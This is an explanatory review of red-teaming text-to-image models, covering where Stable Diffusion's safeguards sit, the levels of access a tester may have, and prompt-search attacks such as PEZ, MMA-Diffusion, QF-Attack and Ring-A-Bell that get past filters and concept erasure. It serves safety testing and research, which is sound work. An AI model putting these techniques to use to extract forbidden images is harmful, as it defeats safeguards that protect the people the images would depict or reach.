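# White-box embedding optimization and black-box feedback loops for red-teaming text-to-image models

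## How an image model reads a prompt and where its safeguards sit

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers usually want the model to avoid some subjects, such as nudity, gore, or the style of a living artist, so they build safeguards. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking those safeguards to find where they fail. For image models, this mostly means searching for prompts that still produce a forbidden picture.

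Testers search for such prompts in two main ways. In a white-box search, the tester has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and uses them to calculate which change to the prompt would bring the image closer to a chosen target. In a query-only loop, the tester sees only what the model returns, so they send a prompt, score the image, revise the prompt, and try again. In both cases, the model or service under test is called the target model, and which search is possible depends on the access its owner grants.

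Most published attacks and defenses use Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released publicly, with its weights, in August 2022. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder. A harmless prompt such as "a French horn on a table" shows what each part does.

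### From words to numbers

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a list of 49,152 entries for CLIP and a limit of 76 tokens per text, with a special marker at either end. Common words generally get one token each, so the French horn prompt is about six tokens plus the markers.

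Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The text encoder, a neural network, adjusts each embedding based on the tokens around it, so "horn" gets different numbers after "French" than after "car". The rest of the image model receives the prompt only as the encoder's output, which is one list of numbers per token.

CLIP itself is a pair of encoders, one for texts and one for images, which place both in the same space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with their captions. For a batch of *N* pairs there are *N*² ways to match an image with a caption, and training pushes up the similarity of the *N* true matches while pushing down that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers *u* and *v* and ignores their lengths:

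$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). After training, CLIP places a photograph of a French horn closer to the text "a French horn on a table" than to "a bowl of soup", and it can score how well any text fits any image.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce computation. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. The diffusion process runs entirely on latents.

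The denoising network learns by undoing damage. Training takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise, and has the network predict the noise with the caption as a hint. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, fits on one line:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

- $z$ is the latent of a training image, and $t$ is the time step, which sets how much noise goes in.
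- $\epsilon$ is the noise itself, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and $z_t$ is the latent after the noise for step $t$ has gone in.
- $c$ is the text encoder's output for the caption.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network and $\theta$ its weights, so $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ is the network's prediction of the noise.
- The double bars with their two 2s give the squared length of the difference between true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise draws and steps.

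Training changes the weights $\theta$ while the captions stay fixed. A white-box prompt search can reuse the same kind of expression, but it fixes the weights and varies the prompt that produces $c$.

To draw the French horn, the model starts from a latent of pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a part and repeats. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, report that the original scheme takes about 1,000 steps and that a later variant skips most of them but loses some quality. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used 25 steps in *Prompting4Debugging*, a white-box red-teaming study. The prompt acts at every step through cross-attention layers, which link each region of the emerging picture to the tokens. At the end, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels. A different starting noise gives a different horn on a different table.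 This matters for testing because the same prompt can produce a forbidden picture on one run and an innocent one on the next.

One refinement, classifier-free guidance, underlies several safeguards. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{with}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon_{\text{without}}$). The model then exaggerates the difference to get $\tilde\epsilon$, the noise estimate it actually uses:

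$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, a number above 1, sets how strong the shift is. Chin and colleagues used 7.5 by default.

### Where the safeguards sit

A developer who wanted to ban French horns could intervene at four points along this path.

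A **prompt filter** checks the text before the model runs and may block or rewrite it. This takes little compute, but the words of a prompt don't reliably predict the picture. For *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 real user prompts likely to lead to offensive images. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from the set 39% of the time. Similarly, a filter that looks for the words "French horn" would pass "a coiled brass instrument with a wide bell".

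**Steering during generation** changes the denoising process and leaves the prompt as written. The simplest form is a negative prompt, in which the developer describes what should not appear. The prediction for that text replaces the no-prompt prediction in the guidance formula, so every step moves away from the unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion, proposed by Schramowski and colleagues, keeps the no-prompt prediction and adds a third one for a written list of unwanted concepts. It steers away from those concepts only in the parts of the latent that the user's prompt is pushing towards them, and it can skip the early steps to preserve the overall composition. On the same 4,703 prompts, negative prompting cut the rate of inappropriate images from 39% to 18%, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut it to 9%. The classifiers used to measure these rates also wrongly flag about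 9% of innocent images, so it is hard to know how many of the remaining flagged images were actually inappropriate.

**Concept erasure** changes the weights themselves. In Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, a frozen copy of the original model acts as teacher for a second copy. Whenever the prompt is the banned concept, the second copy learns to predict

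$$\epsilon^{*}_{\text{without}}-\eta\,(\epsilon^{*}_{\text{with}}-\epsilon^{*}_{\text{without}})$$

The starred terms are the teacher's predictions with and without the concept's name as the prompt. The equation is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The procedure takes 1,000 small updates and needs only the concept's name, because the model generates its own training images. Updating the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it, which suits removing an artist's style. Updating the other layers (ESD-u) removes the concept even when the prompt does not mention it, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for nudity and for objects such as French horns.

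Other erasure methods retrain CLIP's text encoder instead of the denoising network, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Erasure methods don't automatically carry over to newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD, designed for the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.4, failed to erase unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 3 even at the highest learning rate tried. Test results against ESD therefore apply mostly to the older model. Researchers have since written erasure methods for newer designs, including EraseAnything for the FLUX model and *FADE* (2025) for flow models more broadly.

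An **image filter** checks the finished picture. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, used the public code to work out how Stable Diffusion 1.4's filter operates. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, and the filter computes its cosine similarity with 17 stored vectors, each representing a sensitive concept. If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. Three further "special care" vectors lower the thresholds when the picture's embedding is close to them. The developers had published the vectors but not the words they encode. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter did not check for violence.

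Developers can also act earlier by removing unwanted images from the training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. When Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and leave out the prompt filter, steering rule and image filter, because these are all code that runs around the network. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website already generating images that Stable Diffusion's own filter would have withheld. Erasure was meant to prevent this, and in 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights.

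That claim has not held up. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reverses ESD's training on erased models, rewarding the concept that ESD had penalized, and the concept returns. Someone with the weights can therefore undo erasure too, though this takes a round of training, while removing the other safeguards only takes deleting a line of code. Users of a closed service can't remove any of the four. Prompt search tests whether wording alone can bring the French horn back while every safeguard stays in place.

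### Why the right words are hard to find

Even a short prompt has too many possible wordings to try one by one. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are more than 10³⁷ possible eight-token sequences.

Machine learning normally handles searches of this size by following a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each number would alter the result. Embeddings are numbers, so a tester with the weights can compute a gradient for them. But tokens are discrete, so if the tester shifts the embedding of "horn" slightly in the direction of the gradient, the new list of numbers won't match any word. The image model will still accept those numbers, but nobody can type them as a prompt.

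A soft prompt consists of freely chosen embeddings that need not match any real token, while a hard prompt consists of real tokens and works in any text box. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that soft prompts are powerful but tied to the model that produced them, because another model may use embeddings of a different size and meaning. Soft prompts also can't be used against a service that accepts only text.

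The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into real text is projection, which replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. Projecting only at the end loses much of what the search gained, while projecting after every step can freeze the search because a small move often rounds back to the token it started from. White-box methods need a way around these problems. A query-only loop avoids them by using real words from the start, but it has no gradient for choosing which word to change.

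### What counts as a success

Any search needs a classifier, vision-language model or person to decide whether an image counts as a violation. This is easy for French horns, and Chin and colleagues used an image classifier trained on a small public photo collection that includes them. Three tools recur in the literature on content that developers actually ban: a prompt set called I2P and two detectors, NudeNet and Q16. I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", contains 4,703 prompts from Schramowski and colleagues that cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. NudeNet detects nudity and, according to its project page, *Lightweight Nudity Detection*, returns a list of labeled body parts with a confidence score for each. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) presents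 Q16, a classifier built on CLIP that flags offensive or threatening images of many kinds. Q16 is named after the question about such content in a standard form for documenting datasets.

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful, but the definition of an attempt varies between papers. Schramowski and colleagues generate ten images per prompt and report the probability that an image is inappropriate. Chin and colleagues generate three images per prompt and count the prompt as a success if the judge flags any of them. They call the result the failure rate because it measures how often the safeguard fails. If each image had an independent 20% chance of a violation, counting images would give a rate of 20%, while counting prompts with at least one flagged image out of three would give 49%.

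## Deciding what access the test should assume

Before choosing a search method, a tester has to decide whose access to assume. A developer, a person who has downloaded open weights and a paying customer of a closed service can do very different things to the same kind of model, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which of them the tester was imitating. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) similarly conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can properly interpret the results of an AI audit unless the auditors state their access and methods.

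### Four levels of access

The fullest level is access to all the weights. Developers have this for their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open model such as Stable Diffusion. The tester can compute gradients through both the text encoder and the denoising network, read the numbers passing between layers, and retrain the model. They can also choose the starting noise, which is normally random for customers, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Developers also have the training data, internal test results and details of how the service runs. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access and argue that it helps auditors design better-targeted tests.

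A tester with the weights can also switch off a safeguard during the search and switch it back on for the final test. Chin and colleagues tried this on the steering in Safe Latent Diffusion. With the steering at its strongest setting, one variant of their search found a working prompt in 26% of cases when the steering stayed on throughout, and in 41% when they turned it off for the search only. The success rate of a second variant, which keeps the original prompt and inserts new tokens into it, barely changed (38.7% to 39.1%). They think the steering had hidden some weaknesses from the search without removing them. A customer of a closed service couldn't run this comparison.

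At the next level, the tester has only the text encoder. This is common because many image models reuse a public encoder, such as CLIP's, unchanged. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) assumes that the tester can use the encoder but treats the denoising network and the image decoder as closed. Such a tester can calculate how close a prompt lies to a set of French horn pictures and use gradients to bring it closer. But the calculation doesn't show whether the denoising network will draw the horn or an image filter will block it, so the tester has to send the prompt to the target to find out. If a service keeps its encoder secret, the tester needs a surrogate.

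A tester without the weights may still get an image and a numeric score for each attempt. If the score comes from the target's own safety filter, the tester gets one even for blocked images and can see whether a new wording moved the image closer to the blocking threshold. Developers can log these scores, but customers of closed services generally don't see them. A tester can build a local version instead. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's moderation classifier around the open model FLUX.2 and set the threshold themselves. Testers can also score images with their own judge. Anyone who receives an image can do this, but a refused request returns no image to score.

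At the lowest level of access, a tester sees only an image or a refusal. API customers, who send requests to a service from their own software, have this level of access. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, sort the replies into refusals, harmless images and violations. They don't rank refusals below harmless images, because a refusal suggests that the picture contained something forbidden. This clue is useful but weak. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outsider often can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model itself declined, or the user interface cut off the reply.

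The usual labels (white-box, gray-box and black-box) don't always make these differences clear. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, Ring-A-Bell, that prepares its prompts using a text encoder but no other part of the model. Cao and colleagues call it gray-box in their introduction but list it among the black-box methods in their results. It is safer to check which components a search used than to rely on the label.

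### Are query-only tests more realistic?

Cao and colleagues call the closed commercial service the "most realistic and high-risk" setting for red-teaming. Outsiders don't have its weights and may not have its text encoder. Cao and colleagues add that many query-only methods also assume too much, because their designers had one known defense in mind, such as a prompt filter. A real customer doesn't know which defenses a service uses or how many there are.

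This describes the customer of a closed service well, but it doesn't describe everyone who might misuse an image model. Creţu and colleagues offer a formula that helps to separate the cases. They consider a model secure against a particular attacker if

$$t_1+t_2\,Q_\alpha\ge t_{\max}$$

- $t_1$ is the time the attacker spends altering the model, which is zero if they only write prompts.
- $t_2$ is the time needed to generate and check one image.
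- $Q_\alpha$ is the number of images the attacker must generate to succeed with probability at least $\alpha$.
- $t_{\max}$ is the length of time for which the developer wants the model to hold out.

If every image has the same independent chance $r$ of success, $Q_\alpha$ is the smallest $n$ for which $1-(1-r)^n\ge\alpha$. With a 20% chance of a French horn per image, an attacker needs 14 images to be 95% sure of getting at least one. A query-only loop is designed to lower this number by raising $r$ as it runs.

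For a closed service, the developer's main hope is to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. For an open model, $t_1$ matters more, and Creţu and colleagues say that a defense should aim to make altering the model about as hard as training it from scratch. Current models fall far short of that, since existing techniques can alter one in less than an hour on hardware that is cheap to rent.

Creţu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is older than the character, so it can stand in for a model whose developer perfectly removed a concept from the training data. They prompted it five times each with the name and 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, and never got a Sprigatito. They then retrained the model on 200 pictures of the character, and 87 of 100 new images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. When the captions used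 a scrambled version of the name, the count was 85.

A prompt search would have given this model a perfect score, although anyone with the weights and a few pictures could add the missing concept. Downloaders can also leave out the filters, as the previous section described. Someone with open weights may therefore never need a clever prompt, and a white-box prompt search simulates an odd attacker who has full control of a model but chooses not to change it. Creţu and colleagues note that some closed services also sell retraining, which gives customers some of a downloader's control over the model.

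#### What white-box search is for

White-box search is more useful for studying the model than for imitating an attacker. For example, it can help test whether an erasure method removed the concept of a French horn or only broke its link to the name. Retraining can't settle this, because the new training pictures might have reintroduced the concept. A search that leaves the weights unchanged and uses only real tokens gives clearer evidence, since whatever the model draws must come from what the weights already encoded.

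Developers can also use white-box search before release, when they have no customers to imitate yet, and to estimate how badly a safeguard could fail. Casper and colleagues list stronger attacks as one of the main advantages of white-box access. The estimate is only a minimum, though. A search that finds no successful prompt doesn't prove that the safeguard can't fail, because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, nobody can test every combination of prompt and starting noise.

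Chin and colleagues present their method, P4D, as a debugging tool for developers. It optimizes a prompt so that the safeguarded model behaves like an unrestricted one. They defend this approach by arguing that a red team has a different perspective from an attacker and should therefore use all the information it has. They also argue that no prompt should make a model produce forbidden images, even one that a person is unlikely to type.

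Hsu and colleagues see red-teaming differently. They want the tester to stand in the attacker's shoes, and an ordinary attacker can change only the prompt. They name white-box access as P4D's "main weakness" and list four practical limits of searches like it:

- The tester needs the weights of the safeguarded model.
- The tester also needs a similar model without the safeguard.
- The two models need similar architectures, or comparing their noise predictions makes little sense.
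- The loss is an average over random noise, so a good estimate may take many samples.

(The two papers share an author, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, so this is less a clash between rival camps than it may look.)

The objection is decisive for closed services, where P4D can't run at all. It matters much less to developers checking an erased model, because they have both the erased version and the original. But P4D's need for similar architectures can be a problem even for developers. Cao and colleagues report no P4D results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, explaining that its reliance on matching two models' noise predictions limits its use there. A developer who filtered the data before training might not have an unrestricted version to compare against.

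Query-only testing also has a justification that doesn't depend on imitating an attacker. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it tests the actual system and works regardless of the system's internals. Broader access can create risks, such as exposing trade secrets or helping bad actors find weaknesses. Casper and colleagues think auditors need more than the minimum to be rigorous, but the two views are compatible. A developer can run a white-box search on the model and then a query-only loop on the finished service, including its filters.

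### The user who wasn't trying

Both sides of that dispute assume a deliberate attacker. *ART* (2024), by Guanlin Li and colleagues, considers ordinary users who type something innocent and get a harmful picture anyway. Li and colleagues regard this case as more important. Most users are benign, so many more people are exposed to it, and a prompt filter is unlikely to help because the text contains nothing harmful.

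One black-box system uses language models to write and revise prompts based on the images the target model returns. It needs no access to the target's internals, and it counts only the prompts its text detectors classify as safe. It reached success rates of 56%, 58% and 63% on three popular open models.

These figures show that many harmless-looking prompts lead to harmful images, but they don't show how often ordinary users get such images by accident. ART starts each search with a harmful category and related keywords, then steers towards that category, which ordinary users don't do. To estimate the accident rate, a tester would need a representative sample of real prompts, which the company running the service is most likely to have.

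### What an outside tester faces today

A customer testing a commercial service in late 2026 has to get past several safeguards at once. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe services that check the prompt, check the finished image, and use a model trained to avoid forbidden content. Companies update these checks often and don't publish how they work.

Some of the strictness is adjustable. OpenAI's API reference gives two moderation levels for its GPT Image models, "auto" (the default) and "low", which filters less. Kharlapenko and colleagues found "low" much more permissive, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the moderation level. In their local copy, where they could set the threshold exactly, an attack program trained under loose filtering succeeded on 13% of images, but the same program succeeded on none under strict filtering.

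A company's models may also behave differently through its app than through its API. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports asking gpt-image-2 for six images and getting only an error code and a general message that the safety system had rejected the request. The user says that ChatGPT accepts what the API refuses, and that the API sometimes returns fewer images than requested without giving a reason. This is one customer's complaint, but it is a good reason to test through the route that the intended users take.

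OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, returns error code 400 for blocked prompts, but also for badly formed requests and unsupported settings. A script that counts every 400 as a safety refusal would also count the tester's own mistakes. OpenRouter uses separate codes for sending requests too quickly and for reaching a spending limit.

Failed attempts can cost money. EmpirioLabs, another reseller, says in its *GPT Image 2* documentation that customers still pay for an image that the filter blocks after generation. Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 calls for each target and type of content, with three calls per prompt, and moved their larger experiments to the local model to save on API charges. They left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests.

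A tester first needs an account in good standing. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide directs customers to their organization settings before they use GPT Image models. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits, because the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Longpre and colleagues thought this pushed some people towards less important problems, such as testing text models even though images would be more shocking.

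The target may also disappear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that query-only results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only for the version tested. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on May 12, 2026, and shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23. DALL·E 3 was the main closed target in many published studies, including one by Cao and colleagues, and nobody can repeat those tests on the original service. Testers can still repeat tests on an open model if someone has saved a copy.

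### Permission, disclosure and lawful targets

In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to attack an organization's systems. Longpre and colleagues note that AI researchers use the term more loosely, including outsiders who may not have asked for permission. An outside tester should therefore read the terms of service and get written permission if the planned tests would break them. Downloaded models have terms too. For example, the version of FLUX.2 that Kharlapenko and colleagues used has a non-commercial license and an acceptable-use policy.

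Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two protections for good-faith research. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from legal action if they followed the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbor would keep their accounts from being suspended, for example by letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or by offering a clear appeals process. They adapted their definition of "good faith" from the US Department of Justice. It requires that the researcher design the tests to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety.

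There was no agreement in 2024 about when to warn a company or how much to publish. Kharlapenko and colleagues offer a reasonable model. They coordinate with the affected companies before publication and plan to release their code, their local test setup and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withhold the successful prompts, the strategies that produced them, the unsafe images, and the criteria for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse.

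Some images are illegal to create even for a test, so the tester needs a lawful stand-in. Creţu and colleagues studied whether removing pictures of children from training data would stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material. They ran no experiments on such material and used "child wearing glasses" as the target instead. Like the abuse material, this target combines two concepts that a model may have learned separately, and glasses can also make it harder to recognize the person as a child. They acknowledge that the real material is more complex, that their stand-in covers only images with faces, and that they can't legally check whether models treat the two alike.

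Chin and colleagues used French horns and cars because these were the only two objects for which the developers of the erasure method ESD had released erased models. These objects work well for testing erasure, since the tester can compare the erased model with the original and anyone can look at the results. They are no use for testing a commercial service's filters, because the company has no reason to block French horns. A tester can add a filter that blocks horns to a local model, but the result then applies to that filter and not to the company's.

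### Matching the access to the question

| Question | Access needed | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Can wording alone bring back a concept that the developer says is gone? | All weights, ideally with the original model for comparison | White-box search |
| How badly could the safeguards fail after release? | All weights and control of every filter | White-box search, then a query-only loop on the complete system |
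| What could someone do with the downloaded model? | All weights | Remove the filters and retrain; prompt search alone will understate the risk |
| Does a public text encoder make the model easier to attack? | Text encoder, plus images from the target | Search on the encoder, then try the prompts on the target |
| Is the filter's threshold in the right place? | Images and the filter's own scores | Query-only loop at several thresholds |
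| Can a determined customer get forbidden images from a closed service? | Images or refusals only | Query-only loop with the tester's own judge, at a stated moderation level |
| Do harmless-looking prompts lead to harmful images? | Images or refusals only | Query-only loop limited to safe prompts |
| How often does this happen to ordinary users? | Images and a representative sample of real prompts | Run the sample without optimizing it |

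## Optimizing a prompt against the text encoder alone

A tester with access to the whole model may still start with the text encoder alone, because searching there takes less compute. Generating one image takes 25 or more passes through the denoising network, while encoding a prompt takes one pass through a smaller network. The tester searches for a prompt whose embedding is close to a chosen target, and generates images only afterwards.

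The survey by Zhang and colleagues compares three places where an attack on an erased model can define its objective: the encoder's embeddings, the latents inside the denoising network, and the output of an image classifier. They rate the embeddings as easiest to optimize and the classifier as hardest.

### PEZ: a gradient search over real words

The best-known gradient method of this type is PEZ, which Wen and colleagues designed for everyday prompt writing. Given a picture, PEZ looks for a short prompt that will make an image model draw similar ones. If $x$ is a photograph of a French horn, $f$ is CLIP's text encoder and $g$ is its image encoder, the loss for a prompt $P$ is

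$$\mathcal{L}(P)=1-\cos\big(f(P),\,g(x)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the prompt and the photograph point in exactly the same direction. PEZ avoids the two problems with projection described in the first section by keeping a soft prompt in the background while measuring the loss only on real tokens:

1. Start the soft prompt from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Project it onto the nearest real tokens.
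3. Calculate the loss and its gradient at the projected prompt.
4. Apply that gradient to the soft prompt, and don't round the result.
5. Go back to step 2, keeping a record of the projected prompt with the lowest loss so far. Return that prompt at the end.

Wen and colleagues' published algorithm leaves out the record-keeping in step 5 and returns the last projection. A small example shows why the record matters.

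#### One token in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words: "brass" at (1, 0), "coil" at (0.6, 0.8) and "bell" at (0, 1). The target is (0.9, 0.5), and the loss is the squared distance from the target to the projected word. "Coil" is the best word, with a loss of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. "Brass" has a loss of 0.26 and "bell" 1.06.

The soft prompt starts at (0.5, 0.9), where the nearest word is "coil". The gradient of the squared distance is twice the difference between the word and the target, which for "coil" is (−0.6, 0.6). With a step size of 0.1, each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient, so the soft prompt moves by (0.06, −0.06).

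| Updates so far | Soft prompt | Nearest word | Error of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.90) | coil | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.84) | coil | 0.18 |
| 7 | (0.92, 0.48) | coil | 0.18 |
| 8 | (0.98, 0.42) | brass | 0.26 |
| 9 | (0.96, 0.52) | coil | 0.18 |
| 10 | (1.02, 0.46) | brass | 0.26 |

As long as "coil" is the nearest word, the gradient stays the same and pushes the soft prompt in the same direction. After eight updates, "brass" becomes the nearest word and the error goes up. The ninth update brings the soft prompt back to "coil", and the tenth returns it to "brass". A tester who stopped after eight or ten updates and took the last projection would get the worse word.

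The same persistence makes PEZ useful. Suppose the search starts at "bell" instead. One update moves the soft prompt to (0.18, 0.90), which is still closest to "bell". A method that rounds after every step would return to (0, 1) and repeat this move forever. PEZ continues from (0.18, 0.90), reaches (0.36, 0.80) on the second update, and switches to "coil".

In this example, the tester could have looked up the word nearest to the target. The tester can't do that in a real search, because the text encoder sits between the tokens and the target, and changing one token alters the effect of the others.

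#### How well it works

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on 100 images from each of four datasets, using 3,000 updates per image. They generated new images from the resulting prompts with Stable Diffusion 2, then measured the new images' similarity to the originals with a larger CLIP model not used in the search. On images from LAION, a dataset of web images, eight-token PEZ prompts scored 0.697. CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool, scored 0.707 with up to 77 tokens and 0.539 when limited to eight. It also uses a captioning model and a bank of more than 100,000 ready-made phrases.

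### Choosing a different target

The search procedure doesn't depend on where the target comes from. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, use two targets at once in a method called MMP-Attack. They start with a prompt such as "a photo of a car" and look for four extra tokens that will make the model draw a bird and leave out the car. If $v$ is the embedding of the whole prompt, the search maximizes

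$$\cos(v,\,v_{\text{image}})+\lambda\,\cos(v,\,v_{\text{text}})$$

Here $v_{\text{image}}$ and $v_{\text{text}}$ are the embeddings of a reference picture of a bird and the words "a photo of bird", and $\lambda$ is the weight on $v_{\text{text}}$. The method updates the prompt as PEZ does and saves the best result. Success peaked with $\lambda$ at about 0.1 and fell quickly above that, so the reference picture was a more useful guide than the text. To imitate a service that blocks certain words, Yang and colleagues also removed the target's 20 closest synonyms from the vocabulary.

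The MMP-Attack evaluation covered all 20 ordered pairs of five harmless categories (car, dog, person, bird and knife), with 100 images per pair. An image counted as a success only if an object detector found the new object and no longer found the old one. MMP-Attack succeeded on 81.8% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4% from version 2.1. One suffix that turned a car into a bird was "rwby migration reed mone". Adding any one of those four tokens alone still produced a car.

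Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *MMA-Diffusion*, take their target from a written description that a prompt filter would block. The method, also called MMA-Diffusion, starts from random tokens and searches for a prompt whose embedding points in the same direction as the description's, while a list of sensitive words stays off limits. It uses gradients differently from PEZ. Instead of moving a soft prompt, it uses them to rank possible replacements for each token, tries a sample of the most promising ones, and keeps the prompt that matches best. (A separate part of the method alters input images for editing tasks, which is outside the scope of prompt search.)

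On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a detector flagged at least one of four images for an average of 83.37% of the prompts. The rate for a single image, averaged over three detectors, was about 68%. The printed averages for the competing methods don't match the columns beside them, so the individual columns are safer to compare. With Q16 as the detector, MMA-Diffusion succeeded on 84.90% of prompts and the best version of an older method, QF-Attack, on 39.00%.

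### Searching without gradients

A tester can also search the encoder's embedding space without calculating gradients. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduces QF-Attack, which adds five characters to a prompt, chosen to make the new embedding as different as possible from the original. The aim is to make the model draw something the user didn't ask for. The attack is "query-free" because, unlike a query-only loop, it never generates images during the search.

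Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the characters: a gradient method, a greedy search and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and makes random changes to produce the next generation. They measured each attack's effect with the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the original prompt. Over 20 prompts with ten images each, the average score was 0.277 with no attack and 0.271 with five random characters. Greedy search lowered it to 0.255, the gradient method to 0.226, and the genetic algorithm to 0.203.

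It can be hard to explain why a suffix works. For "a black bicycle against a brick wall", the search found a suffix beginning with "E", and some of the pictures looked like the film robot WALL-E. Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether the model was combining "wall" and "E". But adding "E" alone barely changed the score, from 0.293 to 0.297, while the full suffix lowered it to 0.217.

QF-Attack also has a mode for removing one chosen object. The tester writes ten sentences that mention the object, deletes the mention from each, and subtracts the embedding of the shortened sentence from that of the full one. The search then uses only the dimensions where the difference has the same sign for all ten pairs. Ring-A-Bell is similar, but it keeps the whole difference and uses it to add a concept.

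### Ring-A-Bell: adding a concept to a prompt

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an erased model can still draw French horns. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the horn, such as "a musician with a French horn in a park" and "a musician in a park". Hsu and colleagues define the concept vector as the average difference over $N$ such pairs:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\Big)$$

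Averaging over many scenes should cancel out the parks and musicians and leave mostly the horn. The tester then takes any starting prompt $P$ and adds the concept to its embedding:

$$\tilde P=f(P)+\eta\,\hat c$$

The strength coefficient $\eta$, which has nothing to do with the $\eta$ in ESD's formula, sets how much of the concept goes in. Like a soft prompt, the result $\tilde P$ can't be typed, so the last step looks for a real prompt $\hat P$ of $K$ tokens whose embedding is as close to it as possible:

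$$\min_{\hat P\in S^K}\ \big\|f(\hat P)-\tilde P\big\|^2$$

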